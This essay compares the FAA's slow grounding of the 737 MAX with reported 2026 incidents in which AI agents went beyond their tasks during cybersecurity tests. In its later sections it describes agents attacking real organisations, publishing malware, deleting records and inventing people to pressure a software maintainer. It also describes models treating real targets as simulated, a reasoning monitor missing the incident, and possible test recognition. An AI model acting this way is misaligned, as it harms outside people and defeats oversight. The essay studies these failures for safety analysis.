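The FAA had asked for evidence linking two accidents, and only the first of these changes bears on that. Data from Lion Air 610 alone could not have shown such a link. To ground the fleet in November, the agency would have had to apply a different test, such as whether anyone had shown that ordinary crews could survive another angle-of-attack vane failure.

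## How the FAA responded to other Boeing failures

The FAA has grounded Boeing aircraft much faster than it grounded the 737 MAX in 2018–19, even after failures that killed nobody. It grounded the 787 nine days after a battery fire in January 2013, and many 737 MAX 9s within a day of one losing a panel in January 2024. But when engine smoke entered two MAXs in 2023, the FAA let the fleet keep flying, and airlines are not due to finish installing the repair until mid-2028.

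### The 787 batteries

On 7 January 2013, just over a year after the 787 entered service, one of the large lithium-ion batteries in a Japan Airlines 787 caught fire while the aircraft was parked at Boston with no passengers aboard. On 16 January, a battery overheated on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight over Japan, and the crew landed at Takamatsu and evacuated the aircraft. A few people had minor injuries. Both airlines stopped flying their 787s, which made up about half of the 50 in service. The FAA grounded the six US 787s about a day after the Takamatsu landing, and other regulators followed.

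The FAA did not immediately ground the 787 after the Boston fire. On 11 January it announced a review of the aircraft, while its head and the transportation secretary told the public that the 787 was safe. Here too, the FAA waited for a second failure before grounding the aircraft, but that failure came after nine days instead of 132 and killed no one.

Boeing had estimated during certification that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two did so before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such failures by then would have been about one in 20,000, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

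The FAA did not know why the batteries had failed, and said in its order that the root cause was still under investigation. Dickson later cited similar uncertainty as a reason for not grounding the MAX after Lion Air. The cases differed because the FAA had no checklist to rely on for the 787. A crew could do little about a burning battery except land, and the aircraft flew ocean routes that could take it hours from an airport.

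Boeing added insulation between the battery's cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box that vents outside the aircraft. The FAA approved this repair in April 2013, although nobody knew why the cells had short-circuited. A cell overheated on another Japan Airlines 787 a year later, and the new enclosure contained the damage.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unneeded emergency exit opening, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Some people were injured but nobody died, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing*. Alaska stopped flying its MAX 9s that night. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of plug until airlines had inspected them.

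The FAA grounded the aircraft before anyone knew why the panel had come off. The cause turned out to be four bolts that Boeing's workers had not put back. Again, the FAA could not rely on a pilot procedure, because pilots could not keep a panel in place. The grounding also seemed likely to cause little disruption, because the FAA expected each inspection to take four to eight hours and an aircraft could return to service once it passed. But the aircraft stayed on the ground for about three weeks while the FAA settled how airlines should inspect them. The MCAS fault was in the design of every MAX, so airlines could not have cleared individual aircraft by inspecting them.

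### Smoke from the load reduction device

The load reduction device is a safety feature of the LEAP-1B, the 737 MAX's engine. If a bird breaks the fan blades, the engine can shake hard enough to damage the wing. The device then reduces the vibration by letting some bolts separate. But this can also release more than a quart of oil into the air that the engine supplies to the cockpit and cabin, where it arrives as smoke.

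On 5 March 2023 a bird hit the right engine of a Southwest Airlines flight leaving Havana, and smoke filled the cabin. Boeing's safety review board decided this was not a safety concern, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. On 20 December that year a bird hit the left engine of a Southwest flight leaving New Orleans, and smoke filled the cockpit. The captain had trouble seeing past the first officer, a few feet away. Both flights landed safely.

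In January 2024 Boeing told the FAA that the New Orleans flight did not meet its criteria for a safety issue, then reversed itself three days later. It sent crews a bulletin on 9 February, 341 days after the Havana flight. In July Boeing and the FAA agreed on a schedule of more than three years for a permanent fix, software that detects when the device has activated and closes a valve to shut off the contaminated air.

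FAA staff disagreed about what to do until then. FODNews, a trade site on debris hazards in aviation, reported that the agency's accident investigators wanted an emergency directive to change takeoff procedures. Pilots would turn off the air-conditioning units, or supply them from the small auxiliary engine in the tail, until the aircraft reached about 3,000 feet, so that a bird strike just after liftoff could not send smoke into the cockpit. The Corrective Action Review Board considered the proposal on 26 November 2024, almost a year after the New Orleans flight, and rejected it because it would add to pilots' workload and might create new risks.

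That was a reasonable worry. If each of the roughly 612 MAXs at US airlines makes four or five flights a day, the procedure would mean about a million unusual takeoffs a year, and a crew that forgot to turn the air back on could climb without pressurising the cabin. Birds had set off the device only twice. But the investigators' proposal had the advantage of giving pilots a routine task on the ground, whereas the existing plan requires them to diagnose the problem in an emergency, possibly without being able to read their instruments.

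The evidence that pilots could cope with the smoke was better than the evidence that they could cope with MCAS. On the New Orleans flight, the smoke cleared quickly once the first officer pulled the engine's fire switch, which closed the valve, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Warns of Smoke Risk on Boeing 737 MAX*. The NTSB concluded in *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines* that pilots could reduce the smoke, though the software would probably close the valve sooner. Its one urgent recommendation was to ensure crews knew about the hazard and Boeing's new procedures. It did not ask for a grounding or different takeoffs. The FAA told FlightGlobal that it agreed and had already alerted operators.

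### The audit of April 2026

The dispute inside the FAA was one reason the Transportation Department's inspector general examined the case, according to the official notice, *Audit Report*. The audit came out on 21 April 2026. According to its title, the FAA followed its policy "but further assessment is warranted". The inspector general had reached a similar conclusion about the grounding decision of March 2019.

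AviationPros reported that the review board had not dealt with all the accident investigators' concerns. The investigators had objected that the FAA's risk assessment "relied too heavily on human judgement" and that its method "may not be conservative enough". The reviews of TARAM in 2022 and 2023 had made similar criticisms after the MAX crashes.

The inspector general also found that the interim protection depended on training that some pilots might not receive. Airlines differed in what they told newly hired pilots about the device. MAX simulators could reproduce engine vibration but not the device's activation or smoke in the cockpit, so crews could not practise the emergency realistically. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS also did not reproduce everything a crew would face in a real emergency.

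The inspector general made four recommendations, which FODNews lists:

- Tell operators if the software falls behind schedule.
- Extend the warnings to LEAP-1B operators that the NTSB's recommendations had not covered.
- Check that airlines teach newly hired pilots about the device.
- Issue guidance on simulating poor visibility in the cockpit.

The FAA accepted all four recommendations and planned to carry them out over several months. It also defended the review board's process as "an effective tool". None of them requires the FAA to redo its risk assessment or reconsider the takeoff procedure, so the investigators' main objection remains unanswered.

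The schedule may already have slipped. Mexico Business News' *NTSB Calls for LEAP-1B Fixes; Boeing Plans Update by 1Q26* (2025) reported that in June 2025 Boeing planned the software update for the first quarter of 2026. Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 Max Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026) reported that by the time of the audit, the inspector general expected approval for the engine in the second quarter and for the aircraft in the third. Part of the difference may be the time between finishing a design and getting it approved. Neither Boeing nor the FAA appears to have announced either approval by early December 2026, and Boeing keeps delivering MAXs that will need the software.

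Nobody had reported another activation by January 2026. There had been two in the roughly five years since the MAX returned to service. At that rate, about one more would occur by mid-2028, and a larger fleet makes that more likely. As with MCAS, the important uncertainty is how the next crew will respond. Both crews so far succeeded, which is encouraging, but two crews from one airline, Southwest, are weak evidence. The NTSB has since asked for realistic training with smoke in the cockpit, which would better show how other crews might respond.

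### What the 2020 certification law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Senator Chuck Grassley later wrote to the FAA that Congress had been concerned that the agency had not overseen Boeing independently and effectively. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including software that moves the controls without a pilot's command. It also requires them to have a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and correcting hazards. The FAA's rule gives existing manufacturers until May 2027 to comply with this requirement.

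If these disclosure rules had existed in 2016, the FAA might have understood MCAS before it certified the MAX. The rules would have helped less after the Lion Air crash, because by then the FAA knew how MCAS could fail. The law mostly covers aircraft certification and does not specify how much evidence the FAA needs before grounding an aircraft.

A safety management system could in principle help a company recognise how serious a first failure is, but it does not guarantee that reviewers will judge the hazard correctly. Boeing already had its own system by 2023, and its safety review board still dismissed the smoke on the Havana flight.

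The law also created an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture and on the certification work that the FAA delegates to the company. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the agency's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). After the door plug came off, the agency told Boeing to produce a plan for fixing its safety and quality problems, and the FAA (2024) reviewed that plan in May. Five months later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged the FAA's oversight processes "not effective".

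After the crashes, in 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAXs. It gave that power back in July 2026, saying that its inspectors could then spend more time finding problems earlier in production. In November the inspector general opened another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

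### When the FAA treats pilots as the remedy

| Failure | Harm | Time until the FAA acted | Action | Could the FAA rely on pilots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | 189 deaths | 9 days to a directive; 135 to a grounding | Revised flight manual; grounding only after another crash | Yes, through the runaway stabilizer checklist |
| 787 batteries, 2013 | Minor injuries | 9 days from the Boston fire; about 1 from the Takamatsu landing | Grounding | No |
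| Door plug, 2024 | Some injuries, no deaths | About 1 day | Grounding until inspection | No |
| Load reduction device, 2023 | Smoke in two aircraft, no serious injuries | 632 days from the Havana flight to the review board's decision | Software repair, no grounding | Yes, by shutting off the engine's air |

The number of deaths does not explain how quickly the FAA grounded aircraft, since the deadliest failure led to one of the slower groundings. Knowledge of the cause does not explain it either. The FAA understood the Lion Air failure better in November 2018 than it understood the battery or door plug failures when it grounded those aircraft. Knowing how MCAS worked may even have made a grounding less likely, because it allowed the FAA to write instructions for pilots.

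The FAA quickly grounded aircraft in the two cases where pilots could do nothing, and let aircraft fly where pilots had a procedure to follow. Two smaller cases from 2026 also fit this pattern. When crews could not control overheating in MAX cabins with the existing checklists, the FAA (2026) ordered new ones. In the autumn, it investigated a MAX software fault that could switch off automatic flight guidance during an aborted landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* that the FAA then cleared the fault because pilots remain in control when it occurs.

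The FAA was not necessarily wrong each time. Relying on pilots is sensible when they can easily handle the fault, and grounding hundreds of aircraft over a hot cabin would be unreasonable. Relying on pilots becomes dangerous when a crew's mistake would be fatal and nobody has tested whether ordinary crews can carry out the procedure.

Four main cases are also too few to establish a pattern. If two of the four shared a feature by chance, there would be a one-in-six chance that they were the two without a quick grounding. Anyone who checks five such features has about a 60% chance of finding at least one that fits. The number of affected aircraft also fits, since the quick groundings involved fewer: 50 Boeing 787s and about 171 MAX 9s, compared with about 240 MAXs in November 2018 and more than 600 with the load reduction device at US airlines alone. The door plug also came off after the FAA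 had learned from two MAX crashes how dangerous waiting could be, though the FAA did not ground aircraft over the smoke despite that lesson.

The FAA's stated reasons are stronger evidence than the match in the table. Bahrami cited pilots as the backup for MCAS, and the agency gave a similar reason for clearing the software fault in 2026. A proper test would take a large sample of the hundreds of airworthiness directives the FAA issues each year and compare how quickly the agency restricted flying with and without a pilot procedure, for faults of similar severity.

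## Whether an early AI accident would bring correction

People who hope for a warning shot expect AI to fail in small ways before it fails in large ones. For a small failure to bring correction in time, somebody has to notice it, find its cause, choose a repair and stop relying on the system until the repair is ready. Within weeks of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had noticed the problem, found its cause and chosen a repair, but they kept the aircraft in service until after the second crash.

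### The case for learning from early failures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, works on this assumption. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026, about a test that went wrong the month before, describes AISI's purpose as finding such behaviour in controlled tests, so that people can deal with it before developers widely deploy more capable models.

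Aviation shows that an industry can learn from its accidents. Higgins writes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began. Yet the recent risk to a passenger on a US airline has been close to zero. But the learning took a century of accidents, and aviation could learn that way because no crash was bad enough to prevent another attempt.

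John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, writes in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that people in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. If that works for AI, "we probably survive". He therefore thinks the danger lies mostly in cases where this cycle breaks down, and that people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those cases. Researchers usually say the cycle might break down because a very capable AI could do irreversible harm before anyone had a second try, or because it could hide its faults during testing. The cycle can also work badly without breaking down, if feedback arrives late or people are slow to use it.

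Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, doubts that people would act together on a warning. His 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes the reluctance to a fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expects no such signal for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do.

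Will Hunt's 2020 study of AI in aviation is more encouraging. Hunt interviewed experts across the industry and found limited evidence of a "race to the bottom" on safety and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top, according to a University of California, Berkeley, summary quoted by Longterm Wiki. Gupta (2020), also summarizing the study, describes the industry's best approach as using AI first for tasks such as route planning and predictive maintenance, and only later for flight control. That order lets an industry make its early mistakes where they do less harm. General-purpose AI models aren't introduced in that order, because customers can put a new model to many uses as soon as it is released.

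Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, told 80,000 Hours that a developer might keep deploying a model that it suspected was working against the company, partly because more careless competitors would not slow down. This pressure could be stronger in AI than it was for Boeing, because many customers of an AI company could switch to another model in a day, while an airline that gave up on the MAX had to wait years for an Airbus.

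### What the 737 MAX adds

The 737 MAX fleet kept flying and growing between the Lion Air crash and the second crash, although an optimist could reasonably have expected the first to be a useful warning. Nobody could overlook the Lion Air crash, the FAA described the fault within nine days, and the agency had the legal power to ground the fleet.

The case shows that people may keep using a faulty product after a visible, deadly and quickly diagnosed failure, even under a strong regulator. It is a counterexample to the claim that such a warning is enough to bring correction, but it does not show how often such warnings fail. The FAA acted quickly in other cases, grounding the 787 and the MAX 9 after failures that killed nobody.

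The correction to the MAX came late because Boeing and the FAA believed that pilots could manage the danger until the repair arrived, and neither tested that belief. The usual reasons for expecting the cycle of accident and correction to break down don't apply here, since the first accident left plenty of time for a second try and MCAS could not hide anything.

Yudkowsky wrote his essay a year before the Lion Air crash, but foreign regulators behaved somewhat like the students he describes. No regulator grounded the aircraft on its own in November, but many did so within about two days in March. In Yudkowsky's terms, the first crash was a sign of danger, like the smoke, but only the second worked as a fire alarm. Embarrassment explains only part of the delay, since the regulators also had good reason to defer to the FAA.

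A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog compared the MAX with AI directly. The commenter asked what Boeing's managers could have been thinking after the first crash, and argued that the regulator acted only because of public outrage. The commenter also predicted that AI failures will be less visible than plane crashes, so there will be no outrage until it is too late. The FAA's emails cast doubt on the claim that only outrage made the regulator act, because they support the agency's claim that it was waiting for better data. The prediction about visibility is stronger, and events in 2026 partly support it.

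*AI's Wide Open* (Rhue and Washington, 2020) calls the MAX's software "a faulty AI system", and some databases of AI incidents list the crashes. But MCAS was control software that followed fixed rules its engineers had written, and it did not learn from data. The crashes are therefore evidence about how companies and regulators respond to a dangerous failure, but they provide little evidence about how AI models fail. Whether or not MCAS counts as AI, Rhue and Washington's practical advice applies to it. They recommend that such systems draw on many sensors and be understandable to the last person in the chain, and MCAS met neither condition.

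### The AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers and testers disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. An agent is a model that carries out a long task on a computer by itself. In these tests, the agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed its incident on 21 July, according to the iTnews article *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. Testers had told Anthropic's agents that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic reported that one agent, running Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Another agent copied user data from a real company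 and deleted records.

AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection to measure the models' full capabilities, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Agents had gone beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. On 4 August, the day AISI published its report, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation had found new cases.

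| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems during a test; nobody notices | Anthropic |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its incident | iTnews |
| 25–28 July | Agents in AISI's test act against real people and organisations; AISI stops the test | AISI |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents | Anthropic |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its report | AISI |
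| August | Anthropic finds the January incident | Anthropic |
| September | Anthropic revises its explanation of the incidents | Anthropic |
| 1 October | AISI reports that it can resume most of its tests | AISI |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish separate studies of the July test | AISI, Anthropic |

AISI's agents began acting out of bounds four days after OpenAI's disclosure. That is very little time to review a testing programme, and the circumstances differed. But AISI was still running an agent with open internet access and no purpose-built monitoring in the same week as the first public warning. It acknowledged that it had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

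These incidents resemble the Lion Air flight of 28 October more than the crash the next morning, because the fault appeared and people outside the system prevented the worst outcome. AISI handled its near miss far better than the airline did. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert and published an account a week later, while Lion Air's captain left the most important symptoms out of the maintenance log.

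### Was the model at fault, or the test?

None of these authors compares the AI incidents with the MAX step by step. The comparison in the table is new, and some of its rows fit better than others.

| Step | Boeing 737 MAX | Counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Faulty design, or poor maintenance and piloting | A flaw in the model, or a badly built test |
| Interim measure | Written instructions to pilots | Filters, monitors and closed networks |
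| Risk estimate | How often vanes fail, times how often crews fail | How often risky situations arise, times how often the model misbehaves in them |
| Repair | New software that compares both vanes | Retraining, or a new model |
| Decision to stop | Grounding by a regulator | Withdrawal by the developer, or by government order |

The comparison with the 737 MAX fits best in how the incidents were explained. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. Its agents had repeatedly written that the internet they could reach was a simulation, and the company assumed they believed it. In September it withdrew that account. It had found that Mythos 5 tended to disregard strong evidence that the internet was real, which Anthropic called biased reasoning, and to keep pursuing its task even when that could cause harm, which it called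 recklessness.

To test this, Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its behavior. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). They rebuilt the test as a simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

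Both explanations are true, as they were for Lion Air. Anthropic still thinks its incidents would not have happened on a properly closed network, just as Lion Air 610 would probably not have crashed with a working angle-of-attack vane. But closing the network is enough only if the setup was the whole problem. If the model is also at fault, it could behave the same way wherever it has a network connection and a hard task.

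Anthropic publicly corrected its explanation within about two months, although doing so was against its interest. Within weeks, Boeing's safety board also reached the explanation less favorable to the company, but Boeing left it out of its press release that month.

### Safeguards in place of pilots

An AI developer that keeps a flawed model in use relies on safeguards around it, much as Boeing relied on pilots. Automatic filters can block dangerous requests, and monitors can watch an agent and stop it. These safeguards don't get startled, as pilots can, and they can cover every run.

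Anthropic tested its safeguards against the recorded incidents. The filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three it studied closely, and a separate safeguard in its coding product would have blocked two. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Boeing and the FAA never ran a comparable test of the November bulletin on ordinary crews. Anthropic's results are still limited evidence, because known incidents are easier to catch than unforeseen ones.

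A monitor designed to read an agent's written reasoning afterwards and flag sabotage or extreme recklessness missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. A safeguard that relies on the model's own account can repeat the model's mistake, just as the Lion Air captain's stall warning and MCAS both relied on the same faulty vane.

In AISI's test, people were the last defence. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in a secure environment. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Boeing had similarly argued that pilots were the backup, but AISI treated this reliance on people as a weakness. In October, AISI (2026) added that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

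### Estimating the risk

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour about the same as Claude Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, and better than that of all the company's other earlier models. It noted that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. After the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that these checks had not revealed a problem this severe.

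The rating may have been accurate for the situations Anthropic tested, but those did not include a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS similarly left out the alarms that a faulty vane would set off.

The FAA's engineers seem to have been roughly right about how often vanes would fail, but they could only guess how crews would respond. AI testers are in nearly the opposite position, because they can repeatedly put a model in the same situation and count its responses but know little about how often such situations will arise.

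In Anthropic's reconstruction of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Nobody can turn that into a number of expected incidents without knowing how many agents will face a hard task, an open connection and missing safeguards. Two counts show how much depends on the conditions:

- In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. That is about one run in five.
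- Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one in 23,500.

The rates differ by a factor of about 5,000. The comparison is crude because Anthropic's records cover several models and many ordinary tests, and its first scan missed some records. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. An estimate for ordinary use could still fall almost anywhere between these figures, or well below both. AISI wrote that it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other contexts.

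An earlier Anthropic model showed its most worrying behaviour only once the company's staff were using it, although Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argues from this case that tests before release are necessary but that control should depend mainly on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. If the FAA had used repeated authorisation in November 2018, the 737 MAX's permission to fly would have lapsed on a fixed date unless somebody made the case for renewing it.

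### Showing that a repair works

Engineers could point to the fault in the MAX and check the new software against the data from both crashes, but they have no such way to check a fix to an AI model.

Anthropic searched its models and training data and found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. The tendency had generally declined from one production model to the next, and more alignment training, which aims to make a model reliably act as its developers intend, including respecting limits, reduced it further on a test held back from training. In the reconstruction where Mythos 5 did severe harm about 80% of the time, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This is a real improvement but not a full correction, just as MCAS would not have been considered repaired if it still pushed the nose down in response to 30% of faulty sensor readings.

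Even the improvement is uncertain. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, as they were in the reconstruction. They may behave better because of their training, or because they more often recognise a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models mainly recognise tests, developers can learn little from a good result about how they behave in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it is in a simulation.

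More tests help only if they resemble real use. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent runs, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehavior is below about 3/*n*, so showing a rate under one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. Testers can run software that many times, but they can't fly that many test flights. Even then, the result holds only for situations like those tested, and a model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in real use.

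A new model does not necessarily fix the faults of the one before, and it can also be worse. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with every action simulated and the cyber filters off. On 28 September, two months after OpenAI's own incident, AISI reported that the model attempted attacks outside its task more often than two of OpenAI's earlier models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Training a new model may take too long for two months to have made much difference.

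### What developers and legislators stopped

Several organisations quickly halted some of their work. Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, according to a thin account on the news site Forkast. AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed tests. It resumed most of its work about nine weeks after the incident, and described the changes on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

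All of these pauses applied to tests. None of the published accounts describes Anthropic or OpenAI withdrawing a model from customers because of the incidents, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after AISI had tested it. Leaving the models in use was arguably reasonable, because the attacks happened with safeguards off, AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, and Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use. Withdrawing a widely used model over a fault that its safeguards probably contain could be excessive.

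But the pauses are weak evidence that a developer would stop when stopping is expensive. Pausing a test delays some research, while withdrawing a leading model loses the developer revenue and customers. The developer would justify keeping it in use by arguing that its safeguards are good enough until a better model arrives. Boeing and the FAA reasoned the same way when they relied on pilots to handle a malfunction until the new software was ready.

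One response reduced outside scrutiny. In September, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic did not give AISI its latest model to test before release. A company has good reason to be cautious about outside tests after one has gone wrong, but AISI showed with GPT-6 Astra that it could test a model with every action simulated. A developer that avoids outside testers after an incident loses a chance to learn whether its repair worked.

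US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Forkast reported that on 6 August Lieu said AISI's findings made it more urgent to pass the bill before the end of the year. If the bill does what its name suggests, it would ensure that somebody can shut down a dangerous model. The FAA could have grounded the MAX at any time during the five months, but it had no agreed standard for when to do so. A law that provides only the power to shut down a model would leave the same gap.

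In September, Anthropic concluded more broadly that safety research needs time to keep up with what models can do, and said this is one reason it supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". Coordination would address the problem Shlegeris described, because a developer that slowed down would not lose customers to one that didn't.

### Where AI is easier to correct, and where it is harder

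A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it everywhere within hours. It can also release a new filter or an improved version the same day, while airlines had to install the new MAX software on each aircraft separately. The developer loses this advantage once people can download the model and run it themselves, because nobody can recall those copies.

Unlike crash investigators, developers can also replay an AI incident and change one fact at a time, as Anthropic did.

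The records are less helpful than they seem because an attack can be hard to find in them. Searchers had to recover the Lion Air flight recorder from the sea, but they knew which flight had crashed. Anthropic already had records of everything its agents did, but did not know which ones contained an attack. Its first search missed the January incident, which went unnoticed for about seven months, longer than the five months between the two MAX crashes. The company then scanned about 481 million records. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, and the company found no other cases as serious. The difficulty of finding the January incident supports the prediction that AI failures will be less visible than plane crashes, although the public heard about the July incidents within days once the organisations chose to disclose them.

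A flight recorder also stores measurements, while an agent's written reasoning is its own account of what it is doing. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Independent investigation is much weaker in AI than in aviation. An international convention gave Indonesia the Lion Air inquiry, regardless of Boeing's wishes. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an eight-week investigation that can be extended if both sides agree. The terms are generous, giving METR wide access to records and allowing employees to share confidential information. But Anthropic offered them voluntarily, and another developer could choose not to offer any.

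The biggest difference is that an AI model would be harder to fix. MCAS was one component, and the MAX could fly safely without it. Nobody can remove recklessness from an AI model as a separate part, because it comes from the same training that makes the model persistent at hard tasks, which is much of what customers pay for. AISI listed persistence first among the causes of its incident.

### Whether a second accident is soon enough

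Optimists can reasonably reply that correction did come in the MAX case. The FAA grounded the fleet, Boeing rebuilt the software and Congress changed the law. The delay led to 157 deaths, a terrible loss but one that society could survive. If AI follows the same path, people will respond too slowly to the first accident but will act after the second.

The 2026 incidents give this reply some support. Nobody died, testers and developers took only days or weeks to publish what had gone wrong, and AISI changed its methods in about two months. On that evidence, AI organisations can learn from a near miss faster than Boeing and the FAA learned from a fatal crash, at least where learning requires little sacrifice.

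The risk of relying on accidents to bring correction depends on how bad each accident could be. Suppose each serious AI accident has a 1% chance of being one that society cannot recover from. If correction takes two accidents, the total chance of such a disaster is about 2%, and if it takes five, about 5%. But if models become more capable between accidents, so that the chance doubles each time, from 1% for the first accident to 16% for the fifth, the total is about 28%. These figures are invented, but they show why slow learning is more dangerous when the technology is changing quickly.

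Waiting raised the chance of another MAX crash because Boeing kept delivering aircraft, but it did not make the crash worse. The second accident killed slightly fewer people than the first. With AI, waiting could also make the next accident worse. By the time Anthropic explained what Mythos 5 had done in July, it already had two newer models in production.
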